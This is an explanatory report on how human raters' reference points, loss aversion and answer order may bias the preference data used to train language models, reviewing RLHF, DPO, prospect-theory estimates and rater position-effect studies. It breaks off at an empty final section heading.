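# Reference dependence and loss aversion in the human judgments that train language models

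## What do raters judge, and what do reference dependence and loss aversion mean?

Reference dependence is the tendency to value an outcome by its distance from some point of comparison, not by its level alone. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a shortfall from that point more weight than an equal gain. Psychologists and economists have studied both mainly in choices about money and goods. Both matter for language models because developers train these models partly on people's judgments of their answers. For example, someone reads two replies to a question and picks one, or presses a thumbs-down button under a reply. If that judgment depends on what the person expected, or on what they read a minute earlier, the training data reflect those influences as well as the quality of the answer.

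In this report, a *rater* is anyone whose judgment of a model's answer developers use for training, whether a paid contractor or an ordinary chatbot user.

### From a verdict to a changed model

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team started from GPT-3, a model that had learned only to continue text, and hired about 40 contractors. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Contractors also worked as raters. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a rater ranked between four and nine answers from the models. These rankings supplied preference pairs. A *preference pair* is two answers to one prompt with a record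 of which the rater preferred. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 such pairs, so each ranking yielded between 6 and 36.

The team then trained a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. They trained it so that the preferred answer in each pair tended to get the higher number. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting far from the model's starting behaviour. No person judged answers at this stage, so a pattern the reward model had learned from the raters could shape answers to prompts that no rater ever saw. The raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time.

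These raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what someone else wanted. Their instructions were to put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. They agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that preference data in general are not ground truth in the way that answers to mathematics problems are, because people judge under instructions and time pressure, and may favour an answer for its length or confident tone.

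Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their reward models had just memorised the tastes of particular raters. They split the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the verdicts of raters outside the training groups, against 72.4% for raters in them. This result is reassuring about individual quirks, but it is no evidence against a bias that all the raters share, because a shared bias makes new raters' verdicts easier to predict.

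*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons, rankings, numerical scores and good-or-bad judgments among the forms that feedback takes. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert describes Anthropic's early research interface, which had an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, the public site Chatbot Arena, which allowed ties, and the thumbs up or down that many products offer. He reports that almost everyone still trains on pairwise comparisons, reduced to "chosen" and "rejected". Ratings of single responses are also used in training. A 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

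Language models have since come to learn from more than human judgments. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace the change from the single InstructGPT pipeline of 2022 to recipes that also use automatically checkable results, such as correct solutions to mathematics problems. Developers using these newer recipes also train many specialist models and merge them. Human judgments matter most for qualities that can't be checked automatically, such as tone or clarity.

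### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from "she preferred this one" to a number, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. For a prompt x and two answers y₁ and y₂, it sets the chance that a rater prefers the first at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

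where r is the score. Equal scores give a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training a reward model means searching for the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, which comes to minimising −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)) over all pairs, with y_w the winner and y_l the loser. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, that pair adds 0.13 to the total; if it puts the winner 2 points behind, the pair adds 2.13.

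The reward model is not indispensable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to train the language model on the pairs directly. Suppose the aim is the same as in RLHF: a high score, minus a constant β times the distance from a fixed starting model, π_ref. The best possible model π then gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β). Turned round, this equation expresses the score through the model's own probabilities:

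$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. This leaves a *preference loss*, a training objective that adjusts a language model using raters' verdicts. It raises the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks in the wrong order. The method, DPO for short, removes a stage of training but keeps the assumption about raters.

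That assumption is strong. The score r(x,y) depends only on the prompt and the answer. The formula leaves out which answer was on the left, what the rater had read before, how the question was worded and what she expected. It does allow for inconsistency. Some versions multiply the difference in scores by a *rationality parameter* κ, which represents how reliably a rater chooses the higher-scoring answer. At κ = 0 she chooses at random, and as κ grows she almost always chooses the higher-scoring answer. These random errors average out over many verdicts, but a consistent bias towards the left-hand answer remains.

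Critics have found other faults in the assumption. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that different raters want different things, and that people's preferences can run in a circle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of fixed scores can reproduce. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects to inferring the size of an improvement from how often raters choose it. A corrected spelling mistake might win as often as a corrected medical error, and the formula would then give both corrections the same value. Most datasets also hold only one verdict per pair, so there is no frequency to observe. Reference dependence raises a separate problem, which is that even a single rater may have no single score for a given answer.

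Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the choices the formula predicts. Comparisons therefore don't determine where the scale's zero lies. They can show that one answer is better than another, but not whether either is good. Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero themselves, and set it at the average score of the answers their contractors had written.

### Prospect theory's value function

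Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put forward in 1979, gives the zero a central place. It is a theory of how people in fact choose between gambles. Earlier economics had people weigh their total wealth after each outcome; in prospect theory they weigh gains and losses from a *reference point*, the level against which they judge an outcome. Often this is the status quo, though it can be an expectation. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave the value of an outcome at distance z from the reference point as

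$$v(z) = \begin{cases} z^{\alpha} & \text{if } z \ge 0 \\ -\lambda(-z)^{\alpha} & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent α sets the curvature. When α is below 1, each further step away from the reference point counts for less than the one before. The multiplier λ is the ratio of the weight on a loss to the weight on an equal gain, and λ above 1 is loss aversion. The estimates of both come from 25 graduate students, who chose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure sums over three one-hour sessions. The curve was fitted to each student separately, and the median α was 0.88 and the median λ was 2.25. The next section discusses how reliable these figures are.

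Prospect theory's value function applies to raters more readily than its account of how people distort probabilities. Raters compare finished texts rather than gambles, so probability distortion has little relevance, whereas Tversky and Kahneman (1991) extended the value function to choices without risk. Their central assumption is that disadvantages relative to the reference point weigh more than advantages, and they cite experiments in which moving the reference point reverses people's preferences.

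Suppose an answer has quality 7 on a ten-point scale, and for simplicity let value be linear (α = 1) with λ = 2.25. A rater who expects a 5 gets 2 more than she expected, so the answer is worth +2 to her. A rater who expects a 9 gets 2 less, so the answer is worth −2 × 2.25 = −4.5 to her. With the estimated curvature, the values would be about +1.8 and −4.1. If both raters press thumbs up for any value above zero and thumbs down for any value below, the same answer enters the data once as good and once as bad. Reference dependence alone causes this disagreement, because with no loss aversion (λ = 1) the values are +2 and −2 and the ratings are still opposite. λ affects only how much worse the second rater feels.

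Raters' expectations affect comparisons less than ratings of single answers, but they still have some effect. If a second answer of quality 6 is shown beside the first, which has quality 7, both raters prefer the 7, because the value function always rises with quality. The difference in value between the two answers is 1 for the rater who expects a 5 and 2.25 for the rater who expects a 9. If these values are used as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, the first rater picks the better answer 73% of the time and the second 90%.

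For the winner itself to change, something else must vary. Suppose that answer A scores 8 for accuracy and 5 for clarity, answer B scores 6 and 7, and the rater adds up her gains and losses on the two qualities, weighting losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If she compares B against A, B gains 2 in clarity and loses 2 in accuracy, for a total of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5, so she prefers A. If she compares A against B, A's total is also −2.5, so she prefers B. This is a calculation, not an observation of raters, but it gives a reason to study the order in which people read answers and what they have just seen.

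### Anchors, framing, position and sequence

A reference point is in the rater's mind, but experimenters can vary only what is on the screen. They use four terms for the shifts they look for.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor | A value or suggestion that the rater sees before judging and that pulls her judgment towards itself | She learns that an automatic grader gave the answer 9 out of 10, and scores it higher than she otherwise would |
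| Framing effect | A change of verdict that comes from wording which leaves the content the same | "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer is worse?" lead to different winners |
| Position effect | A change of verdict that comes from which answer of a pair appears first or on the left | An answer wins more often on the left than on the right |
| Sequence effect | Dependence of a verdict on items the rater judged earlier: *contrast* pushes it away from them, *assimilation* pulls it towards them | After an excellent answer, a middling one gets a lower score (contrast) or a higher one (assimilation) |

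Framing has the closest historical tie to prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky (1984), in *Choices, Values, and Frames*, told respondents about a disease that would kill 600 people and offered them two programmes. When the programmes were described in terms of lives saved, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, and only 22% chose the certain option, under which 400 people would die. The first wording sets the reference point at 600 deaths, so each survivor is a gain, while the second sets it at zero deaths, so each death is a loss.

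The other effects need not involve a reference point. A rater who skims the second answer because she is tired will show a position effect whatever she expects. Anchors can even work against reference points. If a rater sees a 9 before she scores our answer of quality 7, the 9 raises her score if it acts as an anchor, but lowers it if it acts as a reference point, because the 7 is then a disappointment. Researchers who find a shift have to report its direction before anyone can say which mechanism was at work, and if both operate they may partly cancel. Contrast fits reference dependence, but it could also come from a change in how the rater uses the scale. After several excellent answers, she may start giving a 5 out of 10 to answers she used to give a 7, even though her opinion of them hasn't changed.

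### Three senses of "loss aversion"

The literature on training uses "loss aversion" for three different things, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

Reference dependence can be a bias in the rater's report. A rater who expected a 9 and got a 7 might press thumbs down, even though she would agree the next day that the answer had served her well. Her click misrepresents her own view, so a developer who wants to know that view has a measurement error to remove. The error may not reach the model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which deals with raters in distress, distinguishes the distortion in the recorded labels from the part that remains in the learned signal after many labels are pooled.

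Loss aversion can also be a feature of what people value. Someone who has come to rely on a certain standard of help may mind a drop more than she would enjoy an equal rise, and may stand by that on reflection. Her harsh verdict is then accurate, and correcting it would remove true information about what she values. The recorded clicks look the same whether the verdict reflects an error or a value. Kahneman and Tversky wrote of people's attitudes to gains and losses that "the presumption is that people should be entitled to their own values", but they also called it "normatively essential" that a preference should survive rewording. Asking people to reconsider may not separate error from value. After rereading the disease problem, Kahneman and Tversky's respondents still wanted the safe programme in one version and the gamble in the other, though they also wanted to be consistent.

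Lastly, "loss aversion" can describe the shape of a loss function, where "loss" means a quantity that training reduces. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) present a method that trains on single answers marked desirable or undesirable. They say that two weights, one for each kind of answer, control "loss aversion", and they set both to 1 by default. A developer can raise either weight simply because one kind of answer is scarce in the data, without believing anything about how raters feel.

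## How strong is the evidence for loss aversion, and what does it predict for raters?

Tversky and Kahneman based their estimate of λ, 2.25, on 25 students, yet economists still use it in their models three decades later. Researchers have since published hundreds of other estimates. Most are above 1, but researchers disagree about the typical size, and some deny that people weigh small losses more than small gains. The size matters for raters because it determines for which pairs of answers a shift in expectations can reverse their preference.

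### Estimates of λ

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates from 150 articles, reported between 1992 and 2017. They estimated a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The famous estimate of 2.25 is above that range. Their 2021 working paper reports that about half the studies were laboratory experiments, about half drew on university populations, and 83% used money as the reward.

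The narrow interval is for the average across the literature, and individual estimates vary far more. In the working paper, the median estimate is 1.69 and the mean is 1.97, because a few very large values pull the mean up. In the 85 cases where the original articles reported both the mean and the median λ of their participants, the means averaged 3.47 and the medians 1.71. Part of this gap arises because λ is a ratio. If one person gives losses twice the weight of gains (λ = 2) and another gives gains twice the weight of losses (λ = 0.5), their average λ is 1.25, even though their attitudes are equal and opposite.

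Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, used a much smaller body of evidence. They included only published experiments on gambles that combine a possible gain with a possible loss, and only those whose raw data they could obtain, which left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted one version of prospect theory to all the data and got a mean λ of 1.31. Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, point out that only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion.

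A single gamble shows how much depends on the choice between these averages. Suppose someone can toss a coin to win 100 or lose 60, and value is linear. The gamble is then worth

$$0.5 \times 100 - 0.5 \times \lambda \times 60$$

This comes to −8.7 at λ = 1.955, so she refuses, and to +10.7 at λ = 1.31, so she accepts. The break-even point is λ = 1.67, so she is almost indifferent at 1.69, the median estimate in Brown and colleagues' data.

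Some of the difference comes from method. Brown and colleagues kept each article's own definition of λ and value function, whereas Walasek and colleagues applied a single model. Selective publication may also have raised the larger figure, though probably not by much. In Brown and colleagues' collection, unpublished papers gave a λ about 0.27 lower than published ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Known features of the studies, such as the type of participant and the form of the questions, explained only 14.4% of the variance between estimates.

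Zeif and Yechiam think the usual questions inflate λ. Many experiments offer a list of gambles with a fixed gain and a rising loss. In one, the gain is always $100 and the losses are $10, $25, $50 and $100. A participant who refuses all four gets a λ of 10, and one who accepts all four gets a λ of 0. If people stopped accepting at a random point on the list, their average λ would be 3.47, so careless answers look like strong loss aversion. The rising order may also encourage people to look for a "correct" cut-off, and refusing a gamble also appeals to people because it leaves things as they are.

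Zeif and Yechiam tested these suspicions in six online studies with about 400 people each. With a conventional list, only 22.8% accepted an even chance of winning or losing $6. When the losses ranged from $4 to $8 around the same $6 gain, in random order, 50.7% accepted that gamble, and the mean λ was 0.92. In one study, acceptance of an even gamble fell from 63.8% at $10 to 49.8% at $20 and 34.5% at $40. The mean λ was 1.16 for losses averaging $40 and 1.54 for losses of around $100. Most of these choices were hypothetical. When Zeif and Yechiam used real money, 68.5% took the $6 gamble, but participants were risking an $8 allowance that the experimenters had just given them, and they may not have felt its loss as they would the loss of their own money.

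The same two researchers later reanalysed Brown and colleagues' data and estimated λ at only 1.07 for gambles with equal gains and losses and no ordering, according to *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026).

Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, object to treating a coin toss as a direct measure of λ. Under the 1992 version of prospect theory, people can also distort the probabilities of gains and losses differently. Suppose a person treats a 50% chance of a gain as 0.5 but a 50% chance of a loss as 0.4. If she is indifferent to a coin toss that would win or lose her equal amounts, her λ is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, although her choice suggests a λ of 1. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon therefore used a longer series of questions to separate loss aversion from probability distortion. Among 266 students in Rotterdam, λ was between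 1.25 and 1.45. It fell only slightly when they divided all the sums by 200, which reduced the largest preset gain from €2,000 to €10. These choices were also hypothetical, but the result is close to Walasek and colleagues' 1.31 and counts against the view that loss aversion disappears with small sums.

Experiments on investing also support loss aversion. A person who frequently checks a fluctuating investment sees more losses, so if losses weigh more than gains, frequent checking should make her invest less. Goossens (2025) retested this prediction with far more statistical power than most earlier studies and found the effect in every condition.

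The choice of participants may matter more than the choice of method. In *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2025) offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12. In a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, 60% took the bet, which loses money on average, compared with 28% of students at the University of Pittsburgh. Economists who forecast the results were almost exactly right about the students, but expected only 30% of the general public to accept. A general taste for gambling does not explain the result, because most of the public preferred a sure $5.90 to an even chance of $15 or nothing. With a fuller measure, Chapman and colleagues found that about half the public were loss tolerant, meaning that their λ was below 1. Loss aversion was more common among people with high cognitive ability. Colin Camerer is an author of both this study and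 the meta-analysis that produced the 1.955 estimate, so the disagreement is not simply between two camps of researchers.

Other groups are strongly loss averse. Among the business owners and managers interviewed for *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion?* (2026), 74% had a λ above 1 and 30% had one above 3, and λ rose with market experience. An average of 1.3 to 2 is a fair summary of the experiments but a poor guide to any one rater, or to a group of raters who differ from students.

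### The endowment effect

People often demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the *endowment effect*. The traditional explanation is loss aversion, since sellers treat giving up the object as a loss and buyers treat getting it as a gain. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave objects such as coffee mugs to a random half of their participants and then let participants trade. In one experiment, the median owner asked for $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Brown and colleagues left such studies out of their average because most had not set out to estimate λ, and turning a price gap into a λ requires further assumptions.

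Kahneman and colleagues found that the gap persisted in markets where participants had opportunities to learn. Earlier experiments had found that it shrank with experience, and some economists suspected that it came from bargaining habits, such as asking high and offering low, and would fade as people learned how the market worked.

The later dispute was about whether experimental procedure causes the gap. Plott and Zeiler (2005), in *The willingness to pay-willingness to accept gap*, argued that participants misunderstood how experimenters turned their stated prices into trades. When they used procedures designed to remove such misconceptions, the gap for mugs disappeared. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden reassessed the experiment and confirmed this for mugs, but found a persistent gap for lottery tickets under the same procedures. Unpublished data from the original study showed the same pattern.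 Plott and Zeiler replied in 2011 that their study was meant to examine experiments with goods such as mugs and candy bars, where changes in procedure can make the gap appear or disappear. But Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, failed to replicate Plott and Zeiler's result, so careful procedure, like experience, does not reliably remove the gap.

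Even a genuine gap between buying and selling prices may have a cause other than loss aversion. In their last study, Zeif and Yechiam asked 400 people to name a buying price and a selling price for the same lottery ticket, and also offered them small gambles. The average selling price was 4.28 experimental dollars and the average buying price was 2.47, yet the same people had a mean λ of 0.91 in the gambles. Their choices in the gambles accounted for only 2.9% of the variation in the price gap. The ticket carried a 1% chance of winning 20 experimental dollars, so it was worth 0.20 on average, but buyers offered about twelve times that. Many participants may have misunderstood the task, as Plott and Zeiler would have suspected.

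Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, describes inertia as a rival explanation. An owner with no strong opinion about a mug keeps it because she has no reason to act, and a buyer with no strong opinion keeps her money for the same reason. Neither needs to weigh losses more than gains to behave this way.

### Where the reference point lies

Prospect theory does not specify the reference point, and the experiments do little to identify it. Brown and colleagues found that researchers had assumed a reference point of zero for about three quarters of the estimates, the status quo for 11.5% and an expectation for 3.4%. The choice made little difference to λ. This is unsurprising for money gambles, because a person who declines one neither wins nor loses anything, so zero is also the status quo, but a rater has no such obvious zero.

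One candidate is the status quo, which Bleichrodt and L'Haridon regard as the usual reference point in choices under risk. For a chatbot user, the status quo might be having no answer. Almost any useful answer would be a gain, and λ would not apply because it multiplies only losses. The status quo might instead be the answer she could get from another tool she already uses, which is a higher standard.

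The economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed in 2006 that people compare outcomes with what they recently expected. In their theory, someone who expected several possible outcomes compares the actual one with each of them, weighted by its probability. Suppose two raters receive an answer of quality 7. The first was certain of a 7 and feels neither gain nor loss. The second thought a 5 and a 9 equally likely, so she feels a gain of 2 relative to the 5 and a loss of 2 relative to the 9. With λ = 2.25, her net feeling is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2 = −1.25. Both raters expected a 7 on average, but uncertainty has made the second one less satisfied. Kőszegi and Rabin add this gain or loss to the ordinary value of the outcome, so the answer's quality also affects satisfaction directly.

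A third possibility is that the reference point follows recent experience, perhaps as an average of the last few outcomes, with the newest counting most. A related idea is that people judge a loss by its rank among the losses they have recently seen. If so, the range of outcomes in an experiment affects λ itself, which would help explain why lists with small losses and large gains produce high estimates.

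The three reference points can give different results for the same answer. Suppose a rater has spent the morning on answers of quality 8. Her supervisor tells her, truthfully, that the next batch comes from a smaller model whose answers are usually a 5. The first answer she reads is a 6. If her reference point is having no answer, which counts as 0, the 6 is a gain of 6. If it is her expectation, the 6 is a gain of 1. If it is recent experience, the 6 is a loss of 2, which becomes −4.5 when multiplied by λ = 2.25. A thumbs-down would fit recent experience better than the other two, though she might also have disbelieved her supervisor.

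### Predictions for choices between two answers

If two answers differ in only one quality and the rater compares both with the same reference point, loss aversion cannot make her prefer the worse one, because the value function rises with quality for any positive λ. But the worse answer can have the higher value if the reference point changes between answers. If she compares A, a 7, with an expectation of 9, and then compares B, a 6, with the A she has just read, their values at λ = 2.25 are −4.5 for A and −2.25 for B.

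When a rater judges both answers against the same reference point, λ still affects how consistently she picks the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two disappointing answers differ by one point, she has a 90% chance of picking the better one at λ = 2.25, 88% at λ = 1.955 and 79% at λ = 1.31. For two pleasing answers one point apart, the chance is 73% in each case. Loss aversion therefore predicts more consistent verdicts between two disappointing answers than between two pleasing ones. Finding this pattern would not prove loss aversion, because a rater who reads disappointing answers more carefully would also judge them more consistently. The model represents that extra care as a higher κ rather than a higher λ.

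When answers differ in two qualities, which one a rater prefers can depend on her reference point. For example, answer A might score 9 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, while answer B scores 7 and 6. The rater adds up her gains and losses, with a linear value function and λ = 2.25 for both qualities.

- If she expects 6 for each quality, A gains 3 in helpfulness and loses 1 in safety, for a total of 3 − 2.25 = 0.75. B gains 1 in helpfulness and meets her expectation on safety, for a total of 1. B wins.
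- If she expects 9 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, A meets both expectations and scores 0. B loses 2 in helpfulness and gains 1 in safety, for a total of −4.5 + 1 = −3.5. A wins.

The answers and the rater's λ are the same in both cases, and only her expectations differ. A quality counts λ times as much when both answers fall short of her expectations as when both exceed them. A rater used to very helpful answers therefore penalises a fall in helpfulness heavily, and one used to safe answers does the same for safety.

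This gives a simple condition. Suppose that A leads by a points in one quality, B leads by b points in the other, and a is larger than b. Without loss aversion A wins by a − b from any reference point. The reference point that favours B most lies below both answers on A's stronger quality and above both on B's, and from there A's margin is a − λb. B can win only if

$$\lambda > \frac{a}{b}$$

In the example, a is 2 and b is 1, so the reversal needs a λ above 2. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of 2.25 is large enough, but Brown and colleagues' 1.955 is not. With Walasek and colleagues' 1.31, B could overtake A only if A's lead were less than 31% larger than B's. The number of preference pairs that can change winners therefore depends on which estimate of λ is right.

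Smaller values of λ still shift the frequencies. The table gives the chance that a rater prefers A when the totals are used as scores in the Bradley–Terry formula.

| λ | She expects helpfulness 6, safety 6 | She expects helpfulness 9, safety 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no loss aversion) | 73% | 73% |
| 1.31 | 67% | 83% |
| 1.955 | 51% | 95% |
| 2.25 | 44% | 97% |

Even with a loss-aversion coefficient of 1.31, the share of raters who choose answer A depends on what they expected. A reward model that is given only the prompt and the two answers would attribute the difference to the answers. If one team of raters was used to helpful answers and another to safe ones, pooling their verdicts would average two standards and hide why the teams disagreed.

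The calculation assumes that a point of safety matters as much as a point of helpfulness, that the same λ applies to both, and that value is linear. If the value function is curved enough, the rater's preference can reverse without any loss aversion. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, B wins by 3.65 to 3 when she expects 0 for helpfulness and 5 for safety, and A wins by 0 to −0.41 when she expects 9 and 5. So a reversal after a change in expectations would be evidence of reference dependence, but a researcher would need more observations to conclude that λ was above 1.

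### From money and mugs to answers

A paid rater owns neither answer, loses nothing by rejecting one, and usually earns the same fee whichever she picks. The endowment effect concerns people who must give something up, so it is a weak basis for predicting her behavior. Inertia could affect her if the rating form had a default choice, but that effect would come from the form's design. An ordinary user has more at stake, since a bad answer can waste her time or lead her into a mistake.

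The closest parallel to rating in this literature is shopping, although raters don't pay for what they choose. A shopper compares brands she doesn't yet own, each of which may be better than she expected in one respect and worse in another. Brown and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis of 109 estimates from 33 studies of brand choice, which put λ at 1.49 in its basic model and 1.73 in a fuller one. Estimates were lower when the reference point was external, such as the prices of other brands on the shelf, than when it was internal, such as a price the shopper remembered. If raters behave like shoppers, their own internal standards would produce more loss aversion than a sample answer displayed beside the task.

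Brown and colleagues found no difference in λ between studies with monetary and non-monetary rewards. This is limited evidence that the two are alike, because few of the studies they collected used non-monetary rewards, and they list such rewards among the areas that most need further research.

Experiments that present non-monetary outcomes as losses have had mixed results. In the field experiment *Learning to win by fearing to lose* (2026), university students did better throughout a semester when the scoring system framed their results as losses instead of gains. Zeif and Yechiam (2025), in *The effect of gain and loss framing on cheating*, followed up earlier reports that people cheat more to avoid a loss than to secure an equal gain, and their evidence favoured no effect. Both experiments measured how people act when they have something to gain or lose, not how they judge the quality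 of someone else's work.

Most ratings also involve small stakes. A slightly disappointing reply about a recipe is closer to a $6 gamble than to a $100 one. If Zeif and Yechiam are right, λ for such a reply could be about 1, and expectations would change its score without making disappointments count more than pleasant surprises. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon's results suggest a λ of at least 1.25 even at small stakes. On either account, medical or legal answers might produce stronger loss aversion because mistakes in them can have serious consequences.

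A developer also cannot assume that λ is the same for every group of raters. Chapman and colleagues' results suggest that highly educated specialists could be more loss averse than a cross-section of chatbot users, about half of whom might have a λ below 1. For those users, exceeding an expectation would count for more than falling short of it by the same amount. Measuring λ in language models is no substitute for measuring it in raters, though it also varies among models, from 0.88 to 1.585 in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026).

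## Does the order of two candidate answers change which one wins?

Loss aversion can make a rater prefer the worse of two answers if her reference point moves between reading the first and the second. Order is the easiest feature of a comparison to vary, because an experimenter can swap the two answers and show them again. Most tests on human raters have found that order has a small average effect or none, but some raters favour one side very strongly.

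Researchers measure position effects in two ways. Some assign answers to sides at random and count how often the left-hand or first answer wins, which should be half the time if position has no effect. Others show each pair in both orders and count how often the same answer wins both times. The second measure mixes the position effect with indecision. A rater who decides by coin toss favors neither position, but she picks the same answer twice for only half the pairs. She picks the first position twice for a quarter of the pairs and the second position twice for another quarter.

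### Tests on answers from language models

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) mainly studied model judges in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, but they also tested 75 experienced workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers compared 375 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and three workers judged each of the 750 comparisons, for 2,250 verdicts in all. Two rates measure how often workers chose the first position in both orders and how often they chose the second in both. The larger rate averaged 20% of pairs, below the 25% that coin-tossing would produce. The smaller must lie between 0 and 20%, so the favoured position won between 50% and 60% of all verdicts, and between 60% and 80% of pairs kept their winner when the order was reversed.

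Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, found more stable verdicts in a much larger project. Native speakers of ten Indian languages judged 21,690 comparisons, with three raters for each. About 1,970 of these repeated an earlier comparison with the answers swapped, one for every ten originals. The raters' verdicts were over 90% consistent on average. Leaving ties aside, even if every changed verdict had favoured the same side, that side would have won only about 55% of the time. The team normally used the majority verdict. If the consistency figure is also based on majorities, it misses occasional slips by a single rater.

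Watts and colleagues contrast this result with two earlier reports, one by Wang and colleagues on model judges and one by Wu and Aji (2023), *Style Over Substance*, on human judges. Wu and Aji had 377 Mechanical Turk workers judge 2,640 pairs in both orders, and 20 experts with at least a master's degree judge a sample of 200 comparisons. In their analysis, they describe a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer among the crowd workers and a preference for the second among the experts. But in their introduction they call the crowd workers almost unbiased, so the paper is weak evidence for a large effect. The experts' result is also uncertain because the sample was small. With 200 verdicts, chance alone can move the share for one side by about 7 percentage points in either direction, and the experts' many ties left fewer than 200 verdicts with a winner.

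*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) provides a newer test. It studied how the delivery of answers affects votes on compar:IA, a public French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The site places answers on the left or right at random. The left-hand answer won 50% of decisive votes when the site had generated both answers afresh, and 49% when it had retrieved both from storage. The subset used had only 363 decisive votes, including those on pairs with one fresh and one stored answer, so the test could miss an effect of several points.

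In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), people compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Excluding ties, they preferred the answer labelled A in 58% to 64% of judgments on every criterion except safety. A position effect could explain this, but so could better models supplying answer A more often. Without random assignment of answers to positions, or a second showing in the opposite order, these percentages cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

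### Differences between raters

An average near 50% can hide raters who always press the same button. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators*, looked for such raters in four crowdsourced datasets. They modelled each verdict as the difference between two items' scores, plus random noise and a constant for the rater's preference for the left. Their method set this constant to zero for most raters and flagged those whose verdicts the scores and noise could not explain, aiming for at most about 10% of the flagged raters to be wrongly flagged.

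| Task | Raters | Comparisons | Raters flagged | Their share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which person in two photographs is older? | 94 | 14,011 | 17 | 12% |
| Which text is harder to read? | 346 | 8,000 | 6 | 1.4% |
| Which college is more attractive? | 340 | 8,823 | 36 | 23% |

Some of the flagged raters had clicked only one side. Others had clicked one side most of the time, which Xu and colleagues attribute to fatigue or to pairs that were hard to tell apart. When the researchers adjusted the ranking of photographs to account for these raters, some closely matched faces changed places, and the new order agreed better with the people's true ages.

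Counting how often a rater picks each side is not enough to identify biased raters. In the reading task, two people each chose the left-hand text all six times. The method flagged only the one whose choices agreed with the overall ranking three times; the other's agreed five times. With only six choices per person, either result could be wrong. Because the method assumes that most raters have no bias, it is better at finding a few strongly biased raters than a slight bias that everyone shares.

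The fourth dataset, on image quality, shows how an interface can create a position effect. For one reference image, 13 raters clicked the left side every time. Xu and colleagues found that the left button was selected by default, so a rater could submit a verdict without choosing.

Inattention also affects how people choose from a list. *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018) reports a test on an online labour market in which raters described their experience by choosing one of six phrases shown in random order. They chose the first phrase 25.2% of the time and each of the others 13.9% to 17.3% of the time. Up to 10–13% of raters may not have read the phrases, and others may have stopped at the first one that roughly fitted. The test varied the order of response options, not candidate answers, but a rater could treat two long answers the same way.

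### Why the results differ

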